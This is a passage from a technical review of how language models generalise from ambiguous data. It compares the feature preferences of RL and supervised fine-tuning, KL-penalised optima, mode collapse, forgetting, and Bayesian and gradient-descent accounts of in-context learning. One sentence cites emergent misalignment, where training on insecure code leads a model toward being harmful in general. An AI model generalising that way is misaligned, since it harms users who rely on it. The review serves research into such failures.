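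The general pattern also appears outside language models. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found across several architectures that networks sometimes favour an easy feature over a harder one that predicts the label better. Researchers agree less about what makes a feature easy. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) separates a feature's predictivity, the share of examples in which it matches the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract and use it. Predictivity has an exact formula, but the paper lists several candidate measures of availability from earlier work, including low frequency, the number of parameters a model needs to learn the feature, and how well a linear classifier can detect it before training. These measures could rank the same two features differently.

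### Reinforcement learning on ambiguous prompts

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with RL. The researchers added short prefixes to the opening words of film reviews, and GPT-2 continued the text. The reward was higher for positive text if the target feature was present, and for negative text if it was absent. Another model judged how positive the text was. In one task, the target feature was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the spurious feature was an "A" at the start.

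Across six such tasks, the ratio of description lengths ranged from 0.19 to 5.64. When the training prompts contained no evidence against the spurious feature, GPT-2 earned more reward on conflicting prompts in the tasks where the target was easier to extract. In the three tasks whose targets were hardest to extract, 1, 5 and 50 per cent of training prompts had to contain such evidence before the model did well on prompts with only the spurious feature.

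Two of the tasks used the same features, a dash at the start of the prompt and an even number of spaces in its first 11 tokens, with the target and spurious roles reversed. GPT-2 learned to use the dash without any evidence against the spaces, but it needed the full 50 per cent to learn to use the spaces, and even that success is doubtful. At that level, negative text is correct for three quarters of the training prompts, and the model's reward fell sharply on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. If so, it could do well on prompts with only the dash without having learned to use the spaces.

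Results on prompts with only the target were also mixed. More evidence against the spurious feature clearly improved them in only one task, where the target was a rating out of ten. If the model had learned a rule requiring both features, that would explain much of this, because evidence against the spurious feature does not rule out such a rule. So there is good evidence that RL shares the preference for extractable features, but less evidence that it leads the model to the intended rule once the spurious one fails. The researchers also discarded runs that failed to learn a good policy, and tested GPT-2 on only one pair of features at a time.

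### What a penalty for change preserves

Cruz and colleagues penalized GPT-2 for moving away from its starting point, as many RL methods do. With such a penalty it is possible to calculate how the ideal result depends on the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives output y to some prompt, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training maximizes

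Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The optimum, whose form *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats as a lemma, is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π₀(y) = Z π*(y) exp(−r(y)/β) into the objective. It becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π*.

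Suppose a model uses two strategies that earn the same reward, with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01, and otherwise does something that earns nothing. If r/β is 5, each rewarded strategy gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

| Output | Before training | Before training × exp(r/β) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rewarded strategy | 0.09 | 13.36 | 0.85 |
| Rare rewarded strategy | 0.01 | 1.48 | 0.09 |
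| Unrewarded output | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

After RL, the model usually succeeds, but the ratio between the two rewarded strategies is still 9 to 1 because RL multiplied both probabilities by the same factor. The common strategy stays more likely even if the rare one earns slightly more reward. To become equally likely, the rare strategy would need a reward higher by β log 9, which is 44 per cent more in this example.

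The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood, but it applies only to outputs on the training prompts. Changes in behaviour on other prompts do not affect the objective. For example, a model that classifies by colour and one that classifies by shape both output A for a red round object. Training makes A more probable for that object, but the formula does not determine the output for a red square. If the model wrote out its reason first, "red, so A" and "round, so A" would be different outputs, and the starting preference between them would carry over. Even then, the formula would cover only the training prompts.

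### When training misses the optimum

The 9 to 1 preference depends on the penalty and can grow much larger without it. In a simple case, the model is a table of three scores that a softmax function turns into starting probabilities of 0.09 for the common strategy, 0.01 for the rare one and 0.90 for the unrewarded output. Gradient ascent then raises the expected reward in very small steps, without a penalty. The model samples the common strategy more often than the rare one, so training reinforces it more often. By the time the probability of the unrewarded output has fallen to 0.06, the common strategy has a probability of about 0.93 and the rare one about 0.01. The preference is then about 95 to 1 and still growing.

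*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the narrowing of a model's outputs to the objective of maximizing expected reward. According to the paper, a KL penalty counteracts the narrowing without removing its cause, and developers have to tune it carefully.

The penalty weight can be difficult to tune. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with weights from 0.001 to 0.3. At 0.3, the model kept its variety of solutions on a task called PantryPlan, with a diversity score of 0.931 against 0.91 before training, and solved 82.5 per cent of problems in at least one of eight attempts. On MathIR, the same weight cut that success rate to 20.7 per cent. Repeatedly retraining the model on correct solutions it had already found reached 81.6 per cent there, though with less diversity.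 If a correct answer earns one point, a weight of 0.3 multiplies its probability by about 28 at the ideal optimum, which is too little to make an initially very rare solution common.

Many RL methods also change the target during training or leave it out. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes methods without such a penalty and one method, ProRL, that periodically replaces the starting model in the penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained. In the table's example, reaching the optimum, resetting the model in the penalty and reaching the optimum again would cut the unrewarded output to about 0.0004. The ratio between the rewarded strategies would stay at 9 to 1, but only if training reached the optimum both times.

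### SFT and RL on changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning directly. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B played a card game that required combining four numbers to make 24. Under the rules given in the prompt, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. This is in effect an ambiguous-feature experiment, because "follow the stated rule" and "always count face cards as 10" fit the training games equally well.

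In a navigation task, the model used compass directions in training and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Both this task and the card game had text-only and image versions. RL and further SFT started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used equal compute. The table gives success rates for the card game and per-step accuracy for navigation, both under the changed rules.

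| Task | Start | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made the model worse in all four cases and RL made it better, though RL's gains in the card game were small. This fits the results of Akata and colleagues, whose models seemed to memorize numerical functions under SFT and to learn something more general under RL. Chu and colleagues also found that RL helped and SFT hurt when they changed only the task's appearance. On routes in unfamiliar cities, for instance, accuracy rose from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent with RL and fell to 11.1 per cent with SFT.

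However, the title's claim is too broad, because whether RL generalizes at all depends on the model it starts from. Every RL run that started from the original model, without any SFT, failed because the model's rambling answers gave RL nothing to reward. RL also failed to restore performance under the changed rules when it started from a model with too much SFT, which kept reverting to the rule it had trained on.

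The comparison also changes more than the learning algorithm. In RL, the model trained on its own attempts and received feedback from a checker after each one. Allowing up to ten attempts improved performance on the changed card rules by 5.99 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for a single attempt. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) therefore examines the training data as a possible source of the difference and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap. It also cites earlier results in which SFT on another model's outputs matched or surpassed RL.

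### How far training moves the model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated the effect of the data from that of the algorithm more cleanly. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and measured how much its other abilities declined. At similar performance on the new task, the model forgot much less with RL than with SFT, even without an explicit KL penalty.

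They then studied a small network on a task with many correct answers. The network was given a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so any even digit was correct for a 4. RL rewarded every correct answer, while SFT trained on one chosen arbitrarily. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and its drop in accuracy on that task measured forgetting. The KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the digits, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. The size of the weight change was a much weaker predictor, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

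Two further tests suggest that the training data matters more than whether the method is SFT or RL. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct answers would move the network least, and SFT on those answers caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with RL did about as well as RL. In the chemistry task, dropping the penalties for wrong answers and reinforcing only the model's own correct ones made little difference. RL's advantage seems to come from sampling the training data from the model itself.

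In the example of the two rewarded strategies, the starting model uses the common strategy with probability 0.09, the rare one with probability 0.01, and neither with probability 0.90. The closest model that always earns the reward uses the two strategies with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a KL divergence from the start of 2.30. Always using the common strategy gives 2.41, and always using the rare one gives 4.61. SFT on demonstrations of the rare strategy would therefore move the model much further than RL is likely to. But dropping the rare strategy adds only 0.11 to the divergence, so a model can stay fairly close to its starting point and still lose most of its variety.

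Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem that RL with a yes-or-no reward converges to the closest successful policy. The proof treats training as a series of complete projections onto the successful policies, but ordinary gradient steps don't necessarily carry these out. In the three-score example, gradient steps moved the ratio from 9:1 to 95:1 instead of stopping at the closest solution. The theorem is therefore better evidence that RL tends toward the closest successful policy than that it reaches exactly that policy.

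The forgetting result calls for similar caution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, quotes the R² of 0.96 from the small network, but the R² for the language models was 0.71. In addition, KL divergence measures how far a model has moved, and two models that have moved equally far can behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs.

### Seeds, learning rates and adapters

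Preferences measured after training also depend on the details of training, which some studies varied more thoroughly than others. Warstadt and colleagues used three learning rates, but the highest was only three times the lowest. Lovering and colleagues used three random seeds, which is few because the seed alone can change which feature a network comes to rely on, as it did in the maze experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek. When SFT failed to learn the card game with images, Chu and colleagues tried ten more runs, varying the learning rate and which parts of the network were trained, and none improved as RL had.

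Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings. The settings changed how much a model learned and forgot, but in the digit task the relation between forgetting and KL divergence stayed the same. Others had reported that RL, unlike SFT, changes only a small share of the weights. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, this happened because the low-precision number format rounded small changes away. With higher precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

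Using low-rank adapters could also affect the result. An adapter keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix it modifies. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT and RL both made full-rank changes, which an adapter cannot reproduce exactly. The model might therefore learn a different rule with an adapter than in full training, or the restriction might make no practical difference. The direct test is to train on the same ambiguous data both ways, with several seeds for each.

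### From two features to a prior

Even a perfectly repeatable preference between two features is only a small part of a prior. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of input. If all ten agree in the training data, the data contain only two of these kinds, and 2¹⁰²² different rules fit them. Testing the features in pairs cannot give the probability of each rule, and the pairwise preferences may not even be consistent. A model might prefer colour to shape and shape to size, yet prefer size to colour.

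Correlations between −0.50 and −0.82 are too weak to rule out such a cycle. If description length fully determined the outcome, a cycle would be impossible, because each feature has a single description length. The model may also follow a rule that nobody thought to test, as in the maze experiments. In emergent misalignment, the narrow rule "write insecure code" competes with a much broader one, "be harmful in general", which an experimenter who compared only features of the code would not have tested.

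## What theory says about when the two should agree

Several theories come close to claiming that in-context learning and gradient training are the same computation, in which case one measurement of a model's inductive bias would serve for both. Some researchers describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference, some describe it as gradient descent inside the network's activations, and others describe gradient training itself as Bayesian. Even if all these descriptions are roughly right, the two modes could still favour different rules, because the descriptions do not specify which prior the inference uses or which features the gradient descent works on.

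### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent. A biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that has recognized a biography can predict its next words better. In their idealized version, each document has a hidden concept θ, drawn from a prior p(θ), and a hidden Markov model generates the text. This is a process that moves at random between unseen states, each of which emits tokens, and the concept sets the probabilities of the moves. A network that had learned the distribution of such documents perfectly would continue a prompt with probability

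p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt)

summed over concepts. This is Bayesian prediction, although the training only asked for the next token.

After n examples in a prompt, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one θ* has changed by a factor of exp(n·r), where r is the average logarithm of p(example | θ)/p(example | θ*). If r settles at a negative number, this relative weight shrinks exponentially. But prompts join examples in ways that ordinary documents don't. A biography, for instance, wouldn't normally follow "Albert Einstein was German" with "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". Xie and colleagues prove that prediction still becomes optimal if each example carries more information about the concept than these unnatural transitions can obscure.

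This condition fails when the data are underspecified. For the colour and shape rules, r is 0, so the prior odds between them don't change. On this account, the in-context prior reflects how often pretraining text followed each rule.

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* tested this on 12-layer transformers trained only on numerical functions. In one test, the functions were sums of sine and cosine waves. The model showed no preference among frequencies in context when all were equally common in training, but when low frequencies dominated, it preferred those. In another test, the training functions were linear, with a first coefficient of either 3 or −3. The coefficients implied by the transformer's predictions almost exactly matched those of the ideal Bayesian predictor at every prompt length. So in these small settings, a preference for simple functions in context came from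 the data.

Under the Bayesian account, better pretraining could remove only some errors. For squared error, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's in-context risk into the gap between the model and the ideal predictor, which pretraining can close, and the ideal predictor's remaining uncertainty, which normally shrinks as the prompt grows. For the red square, this uncertainty doesn't shrink with more ambiguous examples. If A counts as 1, B as 0 and the colour rule has probability 0.7, the variance stays at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

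### Departures from the Bayesian predictor

Real language models don't learn their pretraining distribution perfectly, and they fail some tests that an ideal Bayesian would pass. One such test applies to data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.6. Averaged over its own prediction for the next flip, its forecast for the flip after that should still be 0.6. If the forecast would rise to 0.75 after heads and fall to 0.45 after tails, the average is

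0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.63

and no prior over coins can produce these numbers. This requirement is called the martingale property. Capstick and colleagues cite earlier research that found violations of it in language models and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) draws a milder conclusion from the same finding and uses the Bayesian predictor as a reference point, without assuming that a trained network matches it.

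The test doesn't require the tester to know the model's prior, but it assumes that the model treats the order of the flips as irrelevant. A model trained on text, where order nearly always matters, could fail the test while still applying Bayes' rule to a different process from the one the tester has in mind. *Position* (2026) makes the related point that it is often unclear what the single Bayesian target should be for pretrained language models. This ambiguity makes the Bayesian account harder to refute, but also less useful for prediction.

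The departure on new tasks is more informative. A strict Bayesian can never adopt a rule to which its prior gives no probability. Yet *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* found that transformers trained on a sufficiently diverse set of tasks can generalize to tasks outside it. In some runs they did this early in pretraining and later lost the ability. The training data alone can't explain this, so the bias of gradient descent during pretraining must have contributed. Xie and colleagues also found that larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which their theory can't explain because it considers only the distribution of documents.

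### Gradient descent inside the activations

The main evidence that in-context learning is gradient descent comes from linear regression. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, describe two constructions from 2022, one by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues and a simpler one by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues. In the simpler one, the prompt contains N pairs of inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, and a small linear model W predicts y from x. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate η, changes the small model's prediction at a new input x by

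(η/N) Σ (yᵢ − W xᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

Each example contributes its error, weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text, computes sums of the same form. It compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one, and uses the results to weight a value vector from each. If the queries and keys contain the inputs and the values contain the errors, the layer's output is exactly the change that the gradient step would have made. (This requires leaving out the softmax, which normally turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1.)

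Gradient descent in this construction updates W. The transformer's weights store the initial W, but the updated W exists only in the activations and does not persist after the prompt. Fine-tuning would instead run gradient descent on the transformer's own weights. Even if a real language model worked this way, in-context learning would adjust a small model built on the network's features, while fine-tuning would adjust the network that computes those features.

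Training can also find such solutions. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), a linear-attention transformer trained to its optimum on regression tasks performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, and further layers allow further steps. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix, so the step goes further in some directions than in others. A learned preconditioner is one place where pretraining could store a preference among features.

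For many regression tasks, gradient descent and Bayesian inference give nearly the same predictions, so success on them supports both accounts. Shen and colleagues report that Akyürek's group saw gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved like the Bayes-optimal method. Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, constructed tasks where the two accounts predict different results because the noise persists from one example to the next. A Bayesian predictor that knows this can use the last error to correct its next prediction. Zhang proves that the ideal Bayesian predictor beats every method that only minimizes average error on the examples, and reports that trained networks approach the Bayesian predictor. But these networks were selective state space models rather than transformers, and they were trained on these tasks.

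### The claim of implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a bolder claim, that in-context learning in ordinary language models is implicit fine-tuning. Their argument starts from a single linear layer. Gradient descent changes its weight matrix by a sum of products, each combining an error signal eᵢ with a past input xᵢ, so the layer's output on a new input x becomes

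W₀x + Σ eᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The sum has the form of attention without softmax, so attention to the examples in a prompt can be rewritten as a change to a weight matrix. This is correct but proves little about learning, because in gradient descent eᵢ must be the model's error on example i, while the corresponding quantity in attention is computed by the value matrix and need not be an error.

Dai and colleagues therefore compared in-context learning with fine-tuning experimentally. They used GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six classification tasks, and fine-tuned only the matrices that produce keys and values, with one step per example. Of the test items that fine-tuning had corrected, in-context learning got about 86 per cent right with the smaller model and 89 per cent with the larger. But in-context learning was also far more accurate than fine-tuning overall. On one set of film-review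 sentences, the smaller model got 92.7 per cent of all items right in context, and 91.8 per cent of the items that fine-tuning had corrected, so much of the overlap could come from accuracy alone. The measure also leaves out mistakes, which would be better evidence about a shared bias.

Their other evidence was that the two modes changed the network's attention outputs in similar directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, against roughly zero for random changes. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, showed that a normalization step in this measure can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. Without that step, the smaller model's average was 0.10. They also ran the comparison on networks with random weights, which can't learn in context, and found that these scored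 slightly higher than the trained network on most of the tasks. On a second measure, based on changes in attention weights, the trained network did better than the random ones on only some tasks.

Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that the change at a layer during in-context learning depends only on the layers below it, while the gradient at that layer in fine-tuning also depends on the layers above. They designed a version of gradient descent that trains each layer separately, which raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17, still a low value.

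In the preprint *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) derive an exact version of the rewriting that includes the softmax. A prompt still acts like a change to the weights, but the network recomputes each example's coefficient for every query, whereas a fine-tuned network has to use one fixed change for all queries. This makes the open-book comparison precise and gives a reason to expect the modes to differ even when they start from the same features.

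### What Shen and colleagues tested

Some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent, but Shen and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that pretraining on natural text produces such weights. The regression transformers were trained on sequences of input-output pairs from the same family of tasks used to test them, and ordinary language models are not. The hand-built key and query matrices are also much sparser than those in LLaMA-7B, an open language model. At that model's dimensions, the construction would need more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in these matrices to be zero.

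They also point out that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, while gradient descent on a whole batch does not. This doesn't rule out every kind of gradient descent, because updating on one example at a time, as Akyürek's construction does, also depends on order. But when they compared ten orderings of eight examples on LLaMA-7B, in-context learning was much more sensitive to order than stochastic gradient descent or the Adam optimizer.

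Shen and colleagues compared the two directly by giving LLaMA-7B up to eight examples, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and counting how many of the ten most likely next tokens the two modes shared. The two modes shared fewer tokens than in-context runs that used the same examples in different orders. Part of this gap probably comes from the instability of fine-tuning on so few examples, since different fine-tuned versions of the model also shared few tokens with one another. Shen and colleagues couldn't search for every small model that might be hidden in the network, so they tested only a few plausible sets of weights. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. Their results are good evidence against Dai's claim and weaker evidence against gradient descent on some unidentified internal model.

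Similarity to gradient descent is also weak evidence that a model uses gradient descent in context if other algorithms would behave similarly. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning behaves much like both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples.

### How one gradient step affects other inputs

For fine-tuning there is no need to look for a hidden learner, since the update rule is known. Let f(x) be a network's output at input x, and let θ now stand for its weights. Training on one example x′ with target y′ and loss ½(y′ − f(x′))² changes the weights by

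Δθ = η (y′ − f(x′)) ∇f(x′)

where η is the learning rate and ∇f(x′) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For a small step, the output at another input x changes by the product of its own gradient and the weight change:

Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δθ = η K(x, x′) (y′ − f(x′))

where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). The change at x is the learning rate times the kernel K times the error at x′. The kernel measures how much the two inputs rely on the same weights, and it determines how training on one input generalizes to another. Chlon and Huang give the corresponding formula for language models, which sums over pairs of tokens. They mention a fact and its reversal as a case where the gradients can be at right angles. The kernel is then zero, and learning one does nothing, to first order, for the other.

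Now take the coloured objects. Let red be 1 and blue −1, round 1 and square −1, label A 1 and label B −1. The network represents colour at strength 3 and shape at strength 1, and only the two weights on these features can change:

f = 3 × w₁ × colour + 1 × w₂ × shape

The only training example is a red round object with target 1, and both weights start at zero. The kernel is 3² + 1² = 10 between this object and itself, and 3² − 1² = 8 between this object and a red square. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step raises the output for the red round object by 0.5 and for the red square by 0.4. The error is now half as large, so the next step adds 0.25 and 0.2. Training ends with outputs of 1 and 0.8, and the network labels the red square A.

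The final weights are 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplied by the strengths, colour contributes 0.9 of the target and shape 0.1. The ratio is 9 to 1 because a stronger feature gives its weight a larger gradient, and each unit of that weight also has a larger effect on the output.

A Bayesian learner instead divides the credit between colour and shape in proportion to their prior variances. This is its best estimate if its priors for the two contributions are independent normal distributions centred on zero and it learns that the contributions add up to 1.

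| Learner | Credit to colour | Credit to shape | Output for red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, strengths 3 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Bayesian, equal variances | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bayesian, variances 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Bayesian, variances 1 to 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

All four learners fit the training example perfectly. The Bayesian learner with variances of 9 to 1 agrees with gradient descent everywhere, while the one with variances of 1 to 9 gives the red square the opposite label from gradient descent.

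The agreement extends to any number of examples and features. If the kernel stays constant and the outputs start at zero, training to zero loss gives the prediction

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) lists the values between x and each of them, and y lists the targets. A Gaussian process that observes the same data without noise has a mean prediction given by the same formula, with its prior covariance in place of the kernel. The two modes therefore agree when the covariance of the in-context prior matches the kernel of the network's weights, up to a constant factor.

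The two learners can agree even when the strengths and variances don't match. For the red square, both answer A as long as colour has the larger strength and the larger variance. With more features, ranking them in the same order may not be enough. A feature with a kernel contribution of 9 outweighs two opposing features with 4 each but not two with 5 each, although the ranking is the same in both cases. The formula also assumes that training doesn't change the features. Chlon and Huang cite earlier work in which fine-tuning with prompts often behaved as if the kernel were fixed, but long training runs may not behave this way.

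### Gradient training as Bayesian sampling

A separate line of research compares gradient training with Bayesian inference directly. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard and colleagues (2020) asked how often stochastic gradient descent, started from random weights, reaches each function that fits the training data. They compared this with how often random weights that fit the data express the same function. The two probabilities correlated closely for the small networks and data sets they studied. This suggests that the bias of a network trained from scratch comes largely from its architecture and initialization, and less from the details of the optimizer.

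In the two-feature model, the correspondence is exact. The two starting weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. Gradient descent on the red round object moves the weights only in the direction (3, 1) and stops when 3w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the component at right angles to this direction keeps its random starting value. Because the two components are independent at the start, the final weights of each training run are a sample from the posterior that Bayes' rule gives after learning that 3w₁ + w₂ = 1.

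Every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained weights rather than random ones, and repeated runs differ only through such things as the order of the data. Suppose pretraining has left the colour weight at −0.1 and the shape weight at 0.6. The output for the red round object is then 0.3, and training corrects the error of 0.7 by moving the weights to 0.11 and 0.67. Colour now contributes 0.33 to the output and shape 0.67, so the red square gets −0.34 and the label B. The network represents colour just as strongly as before, and the kernel still gives colour nine tenths of the correction, but the starting weights outweigh this advantage. A distribution over random networks contains no information about those starting weights.

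Treating the pretrained network as a single sample from a posterior that already accounts for the pretraining text does not restore the result, because a Bayesian update also depends on how firmly that text fixed each weight. If pretraining had reduced the variance of w₁ to 0.01 and left that of w₂ at 1, the variances of the two contributions would be 0.09 and 1, and a Bayesian update would assign only about 8 per cent of any correction to colour. Plain gradient descent would still assign it 90 per cent, because the gradient does not account for how certain pretraining had made each weight. This may be part of why fine-tuning can overwrite earlier knowledge.

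*A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research*, a forum survey, lists several papers that interpret gradient descent or supervised fine-tuning as Bayesian, and concludes that the Bayesian and gradient-descent explanations are compatible. That conclusion is right, but the priors can still differ. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that a trained model can make Bayesian predictions even if gradient training is not Bayesian conditioning over its weights.

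### What could make the prior match the kernel

There is some reason to expect pretraining to produce a rough match between the in-context prior and the kernel. If colour often determines what comes next in the pretraining text, a good in-context learner should give it a large prior variance. Gradient descent should also lead the model to represent colour strongly, since doing so reduces the loss. The same statistics would then affect both.

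But a feature can be strongly represented for reasons unrelated to how often it determines labels. A network must track capital letters to reproduce text accurately, even if capitalization rarely determines how people classify a sentence. This could help explain why the models of Warstadt and colleagues favoured title case over linguistic features after fine-tuning, although their experiments didn't test that explanation. A full match would also require the squares of the strengths to be proportional to the prior variances. The pretraining loss doesn't directly encourage this, because it scores only the predictions a network makes with its current weights, not those it would make after another gradient step.

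The in-context prior doesn't determine the kernel. An attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix and the result by an output matrix. Doubling every entry of the value matrix and halving every entry of the output matrix leaves the network's predictions unchanged for every prompt, so the in-context prior is also unchanged. But this doubles the gradient for the output matrix and halves the gradient for the value matrix. If the head carries information about colour, colour's contribution to the kernel will generally change. Two networks can therefore behave identically in context but generalize differently after the same fine-tuning. Ordinary training may keep these scales within a narrow range, so real networks probably differ less than this argument allows.

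The optimizer matters too. Adam divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients. In the two-feature example, both weights then move equally, to 0.25, and colour gets 0.75 of the credit instead of 0.9. To match this split, a Bayesian would need prior variances in the ratio 3 to 1. Since the in-context prior doesn't depend on which optimizer a developer later chooses, it can match at most one of the two splits.

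The clearest case of agreement is a regression problem analysed by Chlon and Huang, which satisfies the condition by design because every feature has the same scale and every coefficient has the same prior variance. In this problem, one step of gradient descent with the best step size has exactly the same expected error as one layer of linear attention. With five or more steps, gradient descent needs only 1 to 6 per cent more examples than the ideal Bayesian to reach the same accuracy. If some coefficients had larger prior variances than others, plain gradient descent on the same features would not have the right kernel.

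Developers could also train the two modes to agree. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes an attempt to make gradient updates to a model resemble its in-context learning. An older method, context distillation, fine-tunes a model on text it wrote with a prompt, so that it behaves as if the prompt were still there. In the coloured-objects example, the training data could include the prompted model's own answer for the red square. The modes would then agree on red squares because the data would no longer be ambiguous, but the kernel would still determine the model's behaviour on inputs the distillation left out.

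### Limits on what each mode can gain

Chlon and Huang also compare the two modes without assuming that either is Bayesian or performs gradient descent. They measure learning by the number of bits it saves in encoding the correct answers to test questions, so raising an answer's probability from 0.25 to 0.5 saves 1 bit. They prove that for both modes, on average,

bits saved = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

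The information stored is what the model's memory contains about the answer. This memory is the prompt's stored activations for in-context learning and the updated weights for gradient training. Prior repair is the gain from correcting the model's general expectations, such as which labels are possible. Even a prompt with random labels can provide this gain. Decoding loss is what the model loses by using its memory imperfectly.

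Since decoding loss can't be negative, each mode's gain has an upper bound. In context, the gain is at most the information in the examples that fit in the context window, plus the prior repair. With fine-tuning, it is at most the smaller of the information in all the examples and the capacity of the trained weights, plus the same prior repair. If one mode's measured gain exceeds the other's bound, we know it gains more without running the other mode.

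The theory was tested on a transformer with 104,194 parameters, trained to learn regression tasks in context. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning when there were at least 128 examples and the window held 8, or at least 256 examples and the window held 16. When all the examples fit in the window, in-context learning did better by 2.7 to 7.0 bits. The ceilings were enough to determine which method would do better in 25 of 64 comparisons, and the measured results agreed in all 25. On GPT-2, fine-tuning on passages that fit in the window saved 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token more than reading them in the prompt. The prompt contained the same information, so this difference is a lower bound on how much GPT-2 loses by using its context imperfectly.

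The ceilings limit how much each mode can gain but don't determine which rule it picks. They apply to test questions drawn from the same task as the examples. Suppose the data are equally likely to pair label A with red round objects or with blue squares, and a model starts with no preference between the labels. Learning either the colour rule or the shape rule saves exactly 1 bit per object, which is the ceiling.

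Testing on red squares doesn't help unless someone specifies which rule is correct. If each rule is correct half the time, the examples contain no information about the label of a red square, so the ceiling is 0 bits. A model that gives either A or B a probability of 0.9 loses 0.74 bits on average.

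## Experiments that give the same data in context and through fine-tuning

Theory doesn't settle how often in-context learning and fine-tuning pick the same rule, but researchers can easily test this by giving one model the same examples in a prompt and through fine-tuning, then asking it the same new questions. Several groups have done this since 2022. In-context learning generalized better in some studies, fine-tuning did in others, and some found no difference. These headline results conflict partly because some comparisons were unequal and partly because the tasks differed.

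### What a fair comparison needs

Ghosh and colleagues set three conditions for comparing in-context learning with fine-tuning. First, the task needs a definition precise enough to show which new inputs belong to it, and the model must not have seen the test data in pretraining. Second, both modes need the same examples, and each should run at its best settings. Third, the score must measure the same thing in both modes.

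The last condition is the easiest to overlook. A fine-tuned model is given only the question, while a prompted model is given the question after many examples, so the probabilities they assign to an answer can differ for reasons unrelated to the rule. Suppose the average loss in one mode is 0.6 on correct strings and 0.7 on slightly wrong ones, while in the other it is 0.4 on both. Only the first mode distinguishes correct strings from wrong ones, even though the second has lower loss on the correct strings.

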